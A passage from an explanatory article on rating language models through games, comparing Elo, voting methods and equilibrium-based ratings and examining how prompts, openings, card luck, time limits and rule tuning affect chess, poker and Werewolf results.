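- **Ranked pairs** goes through the head-to-head victories from the largest margin to the smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted.
- **Maximal lotteries** finds shares *qₓ* such that Σ*ₓ* *qₓ* *M*(*x*, *y*) is at least zero for every *y*. This is an equilibrium again, but with margins as the payoffs. To get a full ranking, Lanctot and colleagues remove the winning group and repeat the calculation on the agents that remain.

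All three put an agent first if it beats every other agent head to head. In the earlier example, they therefore put the player who beats both opponents 55% of the time first, while the Bradley–Terry fit ranks someone else first. Copeland's method doesn't account for the size of a victory. The other two depend on the number of games as well as the win rates, so an uneven schedule can distort their rankings.

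Voting methods can also predict results. Lanctot and colleagues tested this on 31,049 online games between human players of Diplomacy, a seven-player game of negotiation and conquest. They ranked the players using most of the games and compared the ranking with the finishing order in the rest. Copeland's method made significantly fewer errors than Elo across 50 random splits of the data. Another voting method, Borda count, did significantly worse than Elo, so the advantage depends on the voting method.

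### The clone example under five methods

The table below gives the results for the cycle of A, B and C before and after the two clones of B enter, assuming every pair plays the same number of games.

| Method | One copy of each | With three copies of B |
|---|---|---|
| Elo (batch fit) | All equal | A +57, each B 0, C −57 |
| Copeland | 1 point each | A 3, each B 2, C 1 |
| α-Rank (large *α*) | One third each | A 43%, each B 14%, C 14% |
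| Nash averaging | All 0 | All 0 |
| Maximal lotteries | One third each, all in the top group | A one third, each B one ninth, C one third, all in the top group |

Copeland's method fails in the same way as Elo, because A now has three victories instead of one. α-Rank also fails, because a population that plays C is now vulnerable to three possible newcomers and so spends less time on C, while a population that plays A is still vulnerable only to C. Nash averaging and maximal lotteries leave the agents tied.

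### The three-player game behind the Werewolf ratings

Werewolf is awkward for all of these methods because each game has eight players and the two sides don't have equal chances. A model that draws the favoured side more often will win more games. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore rate models with an evaluation game that Liu and colleagues designed in 2025 to compare answers to prompts, but they replace the prompts with roles. Besides ordinary Villagers and Werewolves, the roles include a Seer, who can learn one player's identity each night, and a Doctor, who can protect one player.

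The calculation starts with each model's win rate in each role. In the evaluation game, two players each pick a model and a third picks a role. Suppose model X wins 60% of its games as a Werewolf and 70% as a Villager, and model Y wins 40% and 68%. If the players choose X, Y and Werewolf, the player with X gets 0.20, the player with Y gets −0.20, and the third player gets the size of the gap, 0.20. If the third player chooses Villager instead, the gap is only 0.02. The third player therefore has a reason to choose roles in which the models' win rates differ widely.

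Before solving the game, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues adjust the payoffs to allow for luck. They treat each win rate as uncertain and replace the gap between two models' rates with the probability that the first model's rate is really higher. As the uncertainty in a win rate *v*, they give the standard deviation of a single game, √(*v*(1 − *v*)). Taken literally, this formula turns the comparison between 60% and 40% into a probability of 61%, however many games the models have played. The adjustment would then shrink every difference, including those that thousands of games have established.

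The solution is a correlated equilibrium. A hypothetical mediator draws a role and two models from a publicly known probability distribution and tells each player only that player's own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player expects to gain by ignoring the instruction. Many distributions qualify, and the method picks the one with maximum entropy so that as many models and roles as possible get some weight. A Nash equilibrium, where the players choose independently, might put all the weight on the single most revealing role, and the ratings would then depend heavily on luck in that role.

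A model's rating is its average advantage against an opposing model and a role drawn from this list. The rating splits into one contribution per role, which can show that a model is a good liar but a poor Seer. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues resampled the 31,472 games 1,000 times and repeated the whole calculation each time to get confidence intervals.

In the original design, Liu and colleagues penalize one of the two model players for picking the same model as the other, because otherwise both might settle on the strongest model and leave the third player with nothing to separate. The Werewolf version has no such penalty. In the example, X is better than Y in both roles, so both players pick X, the gap is zero in either role, and maximum entropy gives the roles equal weight. Y's rating is then its plain average deficit to X, 11 percentage points before softening. Something similar may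 have happened in the real data, since Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found in a separate analysis of team line-ups that bringing in Gemini 3 Pro Preview improved a team in every role, whichever model it replaced.

### Clones and the choice of equilibrium

In games like this one, maximum entropy gives an option more weight when it is copied. With two options, the most even mix gives each a half. Adding two copies of the second option changes this to a quarter for each of the four, so the second option and its copies together have three quarters of the weight. Liu and colleagues avoid this with what they call affinity entropy, which measures how similar the payoffs of two options are and treats exact copies as one.

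They tested it on 17 language models and 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro judging the answers. They then added up to 500 redundant prompts, chosen because Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly on them. Gemini's Elo rank had fallen a long way after 250 of these. Its rank under affinity entropy stayed the same, but the equilibrium rankings also changed when they used ordinary entropy. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues say only that their equilibrium has maximum entropy. If they mean ordinary entropy, a clone could change the Werewolf ratings.

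Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, avoid choosing an equilibrium altogether. They use coarse correlated equilibria, where players must decide whether to follow the mediator before hearing their instructions. For any list of probabilities *σ*, the rating of an option *a′* is what a player would gain on average by always choosing it instead of following the mediator:

*r*(*a′*) = Σ*ₐ* *σ*(*a*) [*G*(*a′*, *a*₋) − *G*(*a*)]

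Here *a* is a full set of choices, *a*₋ is the choices of the other players and *G* is the player's payoff. The gain is never positive in an equilibrium. The procedure searches for the list that minimizes the largest gain, fixes the ratings of the options whose gain equals that minimum, and repeats for the rest. Several lists may fit equally well, but they all give the same ratings. Marris and colleagues prove that clones do not affect the ratings for any number of players, and that an option never ranks below one that it matches or beats in every situation. For two players with opposed interests, the ratings differ from those of Nash averaging only by a constant.

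As a demonstration, Marris and colleagues rated language models on LiveBench, a benchmark of 18 tasks, using results from August 2024. Four models from four companies tied for first place, each strong on a different task. They regard the tie as correct because ranking specialists requires deciding which speciality matters more. A buyer who needs a single model still has to make that decision.

### Objections to equilibrium ratings

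Ratings based on an equilibrium can give little or no weight to most of the data. Lanctot and colleagues applied Nash averaging to eight programs that play Atari video games, in a version where one player picks a program and the other picks the games on which it does worst. The method gave weight to only 4 of the 54 games. On AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for language models, it put 86.5% of the weight on the one task where GPT-4 did not come first, and GPT-4 tied with GPT-3.5 Turbo overall.

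The same thing can happen when agents play each other. In the earlier example, one player beats each of two others 55% of the time. Nash averaging correctly puts this player first, but it rates the other two only on their results against the winner, so they tie at −35 points even though one beats the other 95% of the time. Lanctot and colleagues' repeated version of maximal lotteries would separate them in its second round.

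Balduzzi and colleagues had already conceded some of this. They called Nash "a harsh master", noted that it takes control away from the user and recommended it mainly for large and varied sets of agents. Liu and colleagues accept that a small subset of prompts heavily influences their ratings, but those prompts separate the strongest models, which was the aim. Their design addresses part of the objection because it no longer picks whatever is hardest for everyone, but it doesn't help someone who wants to compare two mid-ranked models.

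Sensitivity to noise is a more serious problem for tournaments with few games. In an example equivalent to one from Balduzzi and colleagues, agent 1 beats agent 2 in 82% of games, agent 2 beats agent 3 in 82%, and agents 1 and 3 are almost exactly even. If agent 3 has the slightest edge over agent 1, the three form a cycle and all are rated zero. If agent 1 has the edge, it beats both others, and agent 2's rating falls to about −260. A 40-game match is too short to distinguish these two cases. Balduzzi and colleagues prove only that a mix that is unbeatable on slightly wrong data is nearly unbeatable on the true data, not that individual ratings are stable. They mention a smoother method but note that clones affect it.

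Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues use softened payoffs and maximum entropy to handle noise, and their Werewolf ratings had narrower confidence intervals than those from two conventional methods. But narrow intervals only mean that the calculation gives similar results on resampled games, and softening the payoffs probably narrows them.

Finally, new entrants can greatly change the results of Nash averaging. When Lanctot and colleagues added a human player and a program that moves at random to the eight Atari programs, the human replaced one of the four programs tied for first, and only one of the games that had carried weight still did. If a newcomer beats every other agent 51% of the time, Nash averaging gives it all the weight and rates every other agent at −7 points, even if they were hundreds of points apart before. Elo ratings also change when an agent joins, but one newcomer among 40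 agents accounts for only a small part of each agent's games.

The defence is that only copies should leave the ratings unchanged. An agent with a new strategy adds information, so if C arrives and beats the previous leader A, then A's lead over B does mean less. Liu and colleagues have no guarantee for near-copies, but in their tests the rankings changed only gradually. They also checked their chosen equilibrium against 128 others in the same game and found it to be risk-dominant, meaning roughly that it is the safest choice for a player unsure which equilibrium the others will play. That makes the choice less arbitrary, but the equilibrium can still change when a strong new agent enters.

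Researchers also disagree about whether ratings should always ignore copies. Lanctot and colleagues want protection against cloned agents but not against repeated tasks, since an evaluator may repeat a task because it matters. Liu and colleagues reply that protecting only against cloned agents is not enough when anyone can submit prompts. Lanctot and colleagues' position seems reasonable for a game tournament, where the organiser controls the schedule, as long as the organiser states which opponents count and by how much.

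### Which question each method answers

| Method | Question | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Online Elo | How well has this player done lately? | Recent games are more informative than old ones |
| Batch Bradley–Terry | How well did this agent do against this pool? | One constant strength per agent explains the results |
| Elo with extra numbers for cycles | Who will win this particular pairing? | A few numbers per agent capture the cycles |
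| Glicko-2, TrueSkill | How strong is this player now, and how sure can we be? | Skill drifts between games |
| Whole-History Rating | How has this player's strength changed over time? | Skill drifts at random at a steady rate |
| Nash averaging | How does this agent do against a mix that no agent beats? | Opponents are chosen by a perfect adversary |
| α-Rank | Which agents would a population of imitators play most of the time? | New agents appear rarely and at random, and better ones spread |
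| Copeland | How many opponents does this agent beat? | The size of a victory doesn't matter |
| Ranked pairs | Which order respects the clearest head-to-head results? | The narrowest victory in a cycle is the one to ignore |
| Maximal lotteries | Which group of agents is unbeaten as a mix? | Victory margins are comparable across pairs |
| Three-player evaluation game | Who does best in the roles or prompts that separate strong models? | The chosen equilibrium gives sensible weights |
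| Deviation ratings | How much would a player lose by always choosing this agent? | The most stable equilibrium is the right reference point |

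## Experiments that change the test and keep the players

All of these rating methods start from match results, and none shows why a player lost. Researchers can look for the reason by changing a condition of the test, such as the prompt or the rules, and having the same models play again. If the scores change a lot, they depended on that condition as well as on strategy.

### Illegal moves and the wording of the prompt

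Game Arena's chess players get three retries instead of a list of legal moves. Suppose 15% of a model's attempts are illegal. With one attempt per move, its chance of getting through 40 moves without forfeiting would be 0.85⁴⁰, or about 0.2%. With four independent attempts per move, its chance of failing at any one move would be 0.15⁴, or about 0.05%, and it would forfeit about 2% of 40-move games.

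Real errors are not independent, because a model that has misread the board will probably misread it again. They also come late in the game. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that in games with many retries, only about 10–20% of the retries came in the first half. Often the model was in check and proposed a move that left its king in check. The number of retries also varied with the opponent's strength, so illegal moves don't depend only on how well the model knows the rules.

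In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) report that illegal moves caused 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a Game Arena chess competition. They had the same model write a program that checks each proposed move and asks for another if it is illegal. They then tested the checker in 16 two-player games from a different collection, with 40 matches of each. Flash with the checker won 64.8% of its matches against plain Flash and 56.3% against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38.2%. Pro had no checker, so its loss doesn't show that Flash is better at strategy.

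A simpler remedy is to list the legal moves in the prompt. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) rated five combinations of model and playing mode with and without the list, and all five rated higher with it, by 37 to 203 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most, going from 7 points behind GPT-4.1 without the list to 133 points ahead with it. Gemini's two ratings are based on only 18 and 28 games, so this reversal could be luck, but luck is a less likely explanation for all five gains.

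The same study tested the models on 1,000 fixed positions. With the list, Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of legal moves rose from 85.5% to 99.4%, but its share of moves among Stockfish's three best fell from 40.5% to 37.6%. The model apparently replaced illegal moves with legal but mediocre ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved on both measures, and its share of top-three moves rose from 18.2% to 26.1%.

In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) varied the harness more widely. In their standard set-up, a model has to request the board and the list of legal moves before it plays. Two models, both at low reasoning settings, played 30 games per condition against an opponent that moves at random. The table shows their scores in per cent, with a draw counted as half a win.

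| Condition | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard set-up | 61.7 | 73.3 | 11.6 |
| Standard, plus a list of previous moves | 75.0 | 76.7 | 1.7 |
| Board and legal moves printed in the prompt | 71.7 | 96.7 | 25.0 |
| Board in one-line notation | 63.3 | 95.0 | 31.7 |
| One-line notation, no list of legal moves | 36.7 | 86.7 | 50.0 |

The last two rows isolate the effect of the legal-move list. Without it, Grok 3 Mini dropped about 27 points and o4-mini about 8, though a drop of 8 could easily be chance over 30 games. o4-mini was ahead in every condition, but its lead ranged from under 2 points to 50, so the size of the lead is a poor measure of the difference in chess ability.

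Chess skill had little effect on the results of many older models. Kolasani and colleagues also tested 29 models without special training in reasoning. On average, 72% of their games ended because the model failed to give a usable command, while only 3% ended in checkmate by the random opponent.

Prompts also affect results in games other than chess. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025) reports that even carefully written prompts can make scores vary by more than one standard deviation. Omitting the list of legal moves can also keep a model from making meaningful progress in training, as happened with two small models in the chess experiments of *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025).

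An evaluator who wants to measure how well an agent chooses between moves should probably supply a list of the legal ones. Withholding the list makes sense if the aim is to test whether the agent can follow the rules unaided. Publishing ratings with and without the list would be better still, since the difference between them estimates how much of a model's weakness comes from illegal moves.

### Familiar openings and strange positions

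The models in Game Arena's chess tournament all favoured the Sicilian Defence, so their ratings might have depended on how well they knew that opening. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues checked this with a second tournament, in which each game started from one of 20 popular openings, with one move already made by each side. Only the top two of the eleven models changed places. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which had trailed Gemini 3 Pro Preview by 28 points, now led it by 10. Their confidence intervals overlap almost completely in both tournaments.

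This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on one favourite opening, but weak evidence about memory in general, because the 20 most popular openings are also among the best documented.

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) included much less familiar positions. Models were asked for a single move in each of 1,500 positions. One third had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games, one third came from playing ten random moves for each side, and the rest had pieces placed on the board at random. The table shows how often two recent models, at their lowest reasoning settings, proposed an illegal move.

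| Type of position | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Well known | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| After random moves | 8.2% | 17.0% |
| Random placement | 51.6% | 72.0% |

Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their most robust evidence, because the rules are the same in every position. A player who has learned how a bishop moves should still move it legally when the position is unusual.

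The argument is strong but not conclusive. Scattering pieces at random probably leaves the king in check more often than normal play does, and most moves are then illegal. Notation errors also inflate Claude's illegal-move figures. Across the three groups, 14.4% of its answers were not valid chess notation, and these make up nearly half of the moves counted as illegal.

Raising GPT-5's reasoning from minimal to moderate cut its average loss per move, as judged by Stockfish, by 72%. With moderate reasoning, it still lost about 12 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) per move in well-known positions and about 299 in the random ones, where it wrote five times as much text. These averages count an illegal move as a loss of 1,000 centipawns. The models in tournaments usually reason before moving, so the table above probably overstates how badly they would play in unfamiliar positions.

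### New games and disguised rules

A more radical way to rule out memory is to invent a game. *Cards Against Contamination* (Alrashed, Wang and Orabona, 2026) introduces TCG-Bench, a two-player card game in the style of Magic: The Gathering. Anyone can download the program that runs the game, but the 30 cards used for scoring are kept private to prevent contamination, the leaking of test material into training data.

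After a small model, SmolLM3-3B, was trained on 10,000 examples, its win rate against the same opponent rose from 16% to 30%. Of those examples, 2,000 came from expert play of the game and the rest from ordinary conversation.

Alrashed and colleagues present this as a measure of contamination, but it is closer to a measure of practice. The examples showed good play with written reasons, so the model may have learned something about the game. It may also have learned to write its moves in the required format, which could raise its score because the harness replaces any move it can't read with a random legal one. A second copy trained only on ordinary conversation would have helped separate these explanations. Whatever the cause, a fairly small amount of practice nearly doubled the score, so a company that trains its model on a benchmark's game could raise its score a lot without improving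 the model at anything else.

Private cards can leak, because a model has to read them to play. The researchers propose swapping in new cards if they suspect a leak, which they say would keep results comparable over time. Their own data gives some reason to doubt this, because at one difficulty level Qwen3-235B won about 33% of its games with the private cards and 19% with a set of open cards they also published. To link scores on new cards to earlier ones, they would need to run old models and old opponents on the new cards.

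In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (Verma, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the rules and code for new games, and a separate program learns each game by playing against itself. The language models being tested then play against that program, with a list of valid moves in the prompt. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet won 7–9% of their games, while reasoning models of early 2025 won 31–36%. Forfeits are unlikely to explain such low scores, since the models could see the valid moves. But only the opponent had practised each game, so we can't tell how much of the language models' difficulty came from unfamiliarity.

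Disguising a known game gives a cleaner comparison. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) gave four models the rules of 35 games in a logical language and asked for the exact position after five moves. They then replaced every meaningful name, such as "rook" or "capture", and asked again. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 73% to 64% when the new names were random strings, and to 52% when they were misleading everyday words such as "chair". Świechowski and colleagues call the overall decline mild, which is fair for the Gemini models but not for GPT-OSS 120B, which fell from 39% to 8% with random strings. The models ranked in the same order under every disguise. The task tests whether a model can apply rules, not whether it can choose a good move.

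The clearest case of memorization affecting a ranking comes from a game without opponents. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) includes Ace Attorney, a courtroom adventure game with fan transcripts available online. Models whose answers resembled those transcripts scored higher. After the researchers masked names, paraphrased the text and required explicit reasoning, this correlation disappeared and the ranking changed. They made the three changes together, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

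A model's ability to recognise a game is weaker evidence than the experiments above, because a person can recognise chess and still play it badly. *OmniGameArena* (2026) reports that a model could name many games in existing benchmarks from screenshots and describe how they work, and it uses twelve newly built games to avoid this. The experiments above suggest that familiarity strongly affects how well models play but usually has less effect on their ranking. A game with a fixed script is the most likely exception.

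### Playing the same cards from both seats

In poker, a weak player with good cards can beat a strong one for a long time. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues reduce the effect of luck with duplicate poker. Two models play 100 hands with decks shuffled in advance, then replay them with the seats and cards swapped.

Suppose model X wins 40 chips with a pair of aces in the first run. In the second run, model Y holds the aces and wins only 25 from X. X finishes 15 chips ahead, and the value of having the aces has mostly cancelled out. In general, let *s* be X's real advantage on a deal, *c* the luck of the cards and *e* all other luck. X's two results are

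*s* + *c* + *e*₁ and *s* − *c* + *e*₂

and their average is *s* + (*e*₁ + *e*₂)/2, with no *c* in it. If the cards caused three quarters of the variance in a single result, mirrored hands would be as informative as four times as many unmirrored ones.

The cancellation isn't perfect. The models bet differently in the two runs, so the same cards lead to different situations. They also see the history of the current run and may change their play as they learn about each other. Even with 180,000 hands per model, the 95% interval for GPT-5.2's winnings was 40 to 54 big blinds per 100 hands, where a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets.

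The harness shows both players' cards after every hand, even when one player folded, so that models can learn an opponent's habits quickly. Ordinary poker hides folded cards. Running some matches with cards kept hidden after a fold would show whether the ranking depends on this extra information.

White moves first in chess, which is an advantage, so Game Arena gives each model both colours equally often. Kolasani and colleagues estimate White's usual advantage at 35 Elo points. When they gave their two models White instead of Black, the models' scores rose by 17 and 10 percentage points, although 30 games per condition are too few to measure the effect well.

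Mirroring and colour-swapping make a comparison between two players fairer, but the ratings still depend on the choice of opponents.

### When thinking costs time

Time limits hardly matter in most of these games. Game Arena's poker harness, for example, allows 60 minutes per action. Models that think longer usually play better. In *ChessArena*, GPT-4.1 lost about 100 rating points and DeepSeek V3 about 170 when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

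StarCraft: Brood War continues while a player thinks. In *Brood War Bench*, Swerdlow ran 171 matches between agents and observed that older models treated it as a turn-based game and lost their bases while thinking. A single enemy worker wandering into a base could occupy an agent for dozens of seconds. Newer models were more aware of the time they lost by thinking but sometimes made the same mistake.

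The results for different reasoning settings are mixed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol won 12 of 18 games at low effort, 13 at medium and 11 at the highest, which is no real difference. The company's newer Astra model won 14, 16 and all 18, so more thinking seems to have helped. Astra took half as many actions per minute at the highest setting as at the lowest, so acting quickly isn't enough to win.

In Swerdlow's most striking example, Grok 4.6 sent six batches of commands in 43 minutes and never built a fighting unit. It produced about 11,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning, which should have taken only a few minutes, since models typically write dozens of tokens per second. Most of the lost time probably came from a failure to keep checking the game and acting, which is also how Swerdlow describes it.

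A real-time score also depends on factors unrelated to the model's decisions, such as the speed of the model provider's servers. Playing the same match with the game paused during each decision would show how much of a loss was due to delay. Without that comparison, a real-time result applies to the whole agent at a particular speed, which may be what a user cares about.

### Werewolf rules tuned on one model

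Changing the rules of a game can also change which strategies work. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues thought the villagers won too often in early tests of Werewolf. The Seer could announce their identity at once, and the Doctor could then protect the Seer every night.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview played all eight seats in 500 games under each of four rule sets. Each row of the table includes the earlier changes to the Doctor's powers and to ties.

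| Rules | Villagers' win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard | 73.4% ± 3.9 |
| Doctor can't protect themselves | 72.4% ± 3.9 |
| Tied votes eliminate nobody, and players speak and vote in a fixed order | 60.6% ± 4.3 |
| Doctor can't protect the same player two nights running, and the order rotates | 56.7% ± 4.3 |

Together the changes clearly helped the werewolves, but the experiment doesn't show which ones mattered. The largest drop came when the researchers changed the treatment of ties and the order of play in the same step. The ban on protecting the same player twice in a row targeted the villagers' winning plan most directly, but the researchers added it in the last step along with another change, and that step's drop of 3.9 points could be due to chance.

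The final win rate of 56.7% comes from Gemini 3 Pro Preview playing against itself. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues acknowledge that the rate would differ with other models, and they use self-play because nobody can compute the equilibrium of a game played in free conversation. With a model that lies better than it detects lies, the same rules could favour the werewolves. Eight copies of one model may also predict one another unusually well.

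A game balanced this way may not stay balanced when players use strategies that the model didn't try. The new tie rule, for instance, rewards werewolves who can split the village's vote, because the village then loses a chance to remove one of them, while they still kill at night. If a later model learns to split the vote reliably, the game could become unbalanced again under the same rules.

An imbalance between the sides doesn't automatically favour any model, since the ratings compare models in the same role. The choice of tuning model is more awkward, because Gemini 3 Pro Preview also entered the tournament and came first. This doesn't show that the tuning helped it, and removing a plan it used well could just as easily have hurt it. Repeating the experiment with several models, or with different models at the same table, would show whether the balance holds more widely. The tournament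 games already offer a check with mixed tables.

### Do game scores predict anything else?

Few studies have tested whether a model that does well in games also does well elsewhere, and the ones discussed here mostly compare game results with results on other benchmarks.

Kolasani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 (p = 0.089) between chess ratings and scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. These figures imply only seven data points, several of which were the same model at different reasoning settings. With so few, the true correlation could be anywhere from slightly negative to nearly perfect.

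*General Modular Harness* compared eight models on several single-player games and a range of other benchmarks. Scores in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, correlated with scores in mathematics and coding, and scores in Tetris correlated with scores in pattern recognition. With only eight models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant, and some of the many possible pairings will exceed that by chance. Correlations like these could also arise because newer and larger models tend to be better at everything. To be useful as a forecast, a game score would have to predict something that a model's other scores don't already predict.

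Liu, He and colleagues instead changed the player. They trained the small model Qwen3-8B on chess, and it also improved on tests of coding, mathematics and logic puzzles. But part of the training data came from games between other, often stronger, models, so Qwen3-8B may have learned their general way of reasoning along with the chess. It also remained poor at chess when it wasn't given a list of legal moves.

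None of these studies compares game scores with results in practical work such as negotiating a contract or planning a supply chain, although Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues name supply-chain planning as one use of the skills their games test. Even results in one game don't reliably predict results in another. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the top model in the group's main chess tournament, lost money at poker.

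## Round-robin tournaments between language models

In a round-robin, every entrant plays the same opponents equally often, so no entrant benefits from easier opponents. The results also fill the whole payoff table, so researchers can check for cycles. A knockout with eight entrants has seven matches, and the winner plays only three of the other entrants. Game Arena uses knockouts mainly as entertainment. Google launched the platform with a knockout exhibition but said the official rankings would come from a round-robin. When the platform added poker, Kelly announced a three-day knockout for the top eight models, with the full leaderboard due on the last day.

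### The pilot tournaments of early 2026

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues entered eleven models in chess, ten in poker and eight in Werewolf. The models came from five companies and played 2,200 games of chess (40 per pair), 900,000 hands of poker (20,000 per pair) and 31,472 games of Werewolf. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. Only five of the eleven chess models still appeared in the platform's November 2026 ranking, and the highest of them was 23rd out of 39.

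The table shows the eight models that played all three games. The poker column gives big blinds won per 100 hands, and the Werewolf column gives the evaluation-game rating in percentage points.

| Model | Chess (Elo) | Poker | Werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | −15.2 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1297 | +5.5 | −0.36 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 | −1.12 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 | −5.28 |
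| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 632 | −19.2 | −5.23 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 | −6.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 | −1.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +12.8 | −3.67 |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first in chess and Werewolf but lost money at poker, which GPT-5.2 won easily. The two Claude models were at the bottom of this group in chess but in the top half in poker. Across the eight models, the rank correlation (1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones) is 0.62 between chess and Werewolf, 0.21 between Werewolf and poker, and 0.02 between chess and poker. With so few models, even 0.62 could be due to chance, but the chess ranking clearly did not predict the poker ranking.

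The models' playing styles explain some of this. In two-player poker, both players pay a forced bet on every hand, so a player who waits for good cards steadily loses chips. Gemini 3 Pro Preview raised with only 53% of its hands when it acted first, and it folded 44% of the time when it had posted the big blind and the opponent raised. In the same situations, GPT-5.2 raised with 92% of its hands and folded 8% of the time. But aggression alone doesn't win, since GPT-5 mini raised with 98% of its hands when it acted first and finished last by a wide margin.

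The order of the chess tiers is fairly certain, but the rating gaps between them are less certain. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's lead of 1325 points over DeepSeek V3.2, the last of the eleven, implies that DeepSeek would score about one point in 2,000 games. A 40-game match cannot test this, because DeepSeek would also lose almost every game if the gap were 800 points. The 1325-point figure comes from adding up the leads between the models ranked between these two, which is valid only if the Bradley–Terry model's assumption that leads are additive holds.

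### What Grok 4's poker average hides

Grok 4 finished third in poker, winning 27.1 big blinds per 100 hands, but it won more than half of its matches against only three of its nine opponents. It won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, the most one-sided result of the tournament.

The average is calculated from chips and the record from matches, so an agent can narrowly lose most of its matches against an opponent, win the rest by large margins and finish ahead in chips. A very large win against one opponent can also offset small losses to several others. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute Grok 4's result to large margins in favourable pairings.

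The house took no fee, so the winnings of all ten models add up to zero, and GPT-5 mini's losses gave the other nine an average profit of 10.5 big blinds per 100 hands. Gemini 3 Flash Preview's profit of 5.5 was below that average. Without GPT-5 mini, the average for the nine would be zero.

Grok 4 averaged 27.1 over nine opponents, for a total of 244. If 150 of this came from GPT-5 mini, Grok 4's average against the other eight would be 94/8, or about 12. The 95% interval for its overall average, from 15 to 39, was the widest of the ten models, which fits its style of play. When an opponent opened with a raise, Grok 4 re-raised 57% of the time, compared with 35% for the next most aggressive model. Re-raising builds large pots, which make results more variable.

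Third place is probably not unfair, because the models were instructed to maximise their expected winnings, using equilibrium play as a baseline and departing from it only to exploit an opponent's habits. An equilibrium strategy never loses on average in two-player poker, but it may win much less from a weak player than a strategy aimed at that player's mistakes. The models also saw their opponent's cards after every hand, which made those mistakes easier to find. Grok 4's result is good evidence that it can take chips from weak players under these conditions, but little evidence of how it would do against strong ones.

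The individual pairings are useful for judging how models perform against strong opponents. GPT-5.2 won between 57% and 76% of its matches against every opponent. OpenAI's o3, which came second with 29.7 big blinds per 100 hands, lost only to GPT-5.2 and split its matches evenly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. At the other end, GPT-5 mini had a winning record against both Gemini models, including 65% against Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and lost to the other seven. If either Gemini model had a winning record against any of those seven, the match results contain a cycle.

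### Cycles in the Werewolf results

The pilot report tests for cycles only in Werewolf. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues counted each win by model A's team over model B's as a vote for A over B, and drew an arrow from A to B if A had more of these votes. In the full set of 31,472 games, the arrows form no cycle, and the eight models line up in a single order.

To see how the number of cycles depends on the number of games, the study drew 1,000 random samples from the records, with replacement. Samples as large as the original averaged 0.047 cycles, so fewer than one in twenty had any. Samples of 1,000 games averaged 2.048 cycles.

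Those extra cycles are noise. If three agents are exactly equal and luck decides each pairing, they form a cycle one time in four. Eight equal agents make up 56 groups of three, so luck alone would produce 14 three-way cycles on average. The Werewolf models were not equal, but some were close. Gemini 3 Flash Preview's Elo rating was 2 points above GPT-5.2's and 14 above Claude Opus 4.5's, which means it would be expected to win about 50.3% and 52% of its encounters with them. In 1,000 games, two given models are on opposite teams roughly 400 times, and luck can easily shift a win rate over 400 games by two or three percentage points. A researcher who stopped at 1,000 games could have reported two cycles and looked for strategies to explain them.

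Many tournaments are far smaller. *Who is a Better Player* (2025) had 20 players compete in five types of game and counted the loops in the results. Each pair met three times in each type of game, once in each of three tournaments. If no games are drawn, a player with a 100-point Elo lead loses a single game 36% of the time and loses at least two games out of three about 30% of the time. With so few games per pair, some of the loops will be due to luck, so the count needs to be compared with the number that an ordinary Elo model would produce by chance.

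Werewolf may also be a poor game for detecting cycles. Each encounter between two models involves six other players, whose play blurs any special advantage one model has over the other. The votes also combine all the roles, so if one model is good at deceiving a particular rival but bad at catching its lies, the two effects could partly cancel. The result therefore doesn't contradict the spinning-top hypothesis, which predicts many cycles among mid-level players. Chess and two-player poker would test this more directly.

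### Why the Werewolf rankings agree

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ranked the eight models by Elo, Copeland's method, ranked pairs and the evaluation game, and all four gave the same order. Copeland's method and ranked pairs had to agree, because they always produce the same ranking when every pair has a clear winner and there are no cycles. The agreement with Elo is more informative, because Elo can put the wrong player first even without a cycle, as in Bertrand and colleagues' example of a player who narrowly beats everyone but is not ranked first.

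The distances between models vary more across methods. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is about a third of the way from first place to last on the Elo scale and more than halfway in the evaluation game. Neither method clearly separates the most closely ranked models. GPT-5.2's 95% interval in the ranked-pairs order runs from second to fourth.

The report also tries to rank pairs of teammates to find out which models cooperate well. The eight models make 28 pairs, and their results were too close to rank with confidence. Small differences between teams are a more likely explanation than missing data, which the report suggests as a possible reason because 368 of the 756 cells in its comparison table are empty. Of those cells, 336 can never be filled, because two pairs that share a model cannot oppose each other. Only 32 of the 420 possible comparisons are missing.

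### Ten games and 39 models

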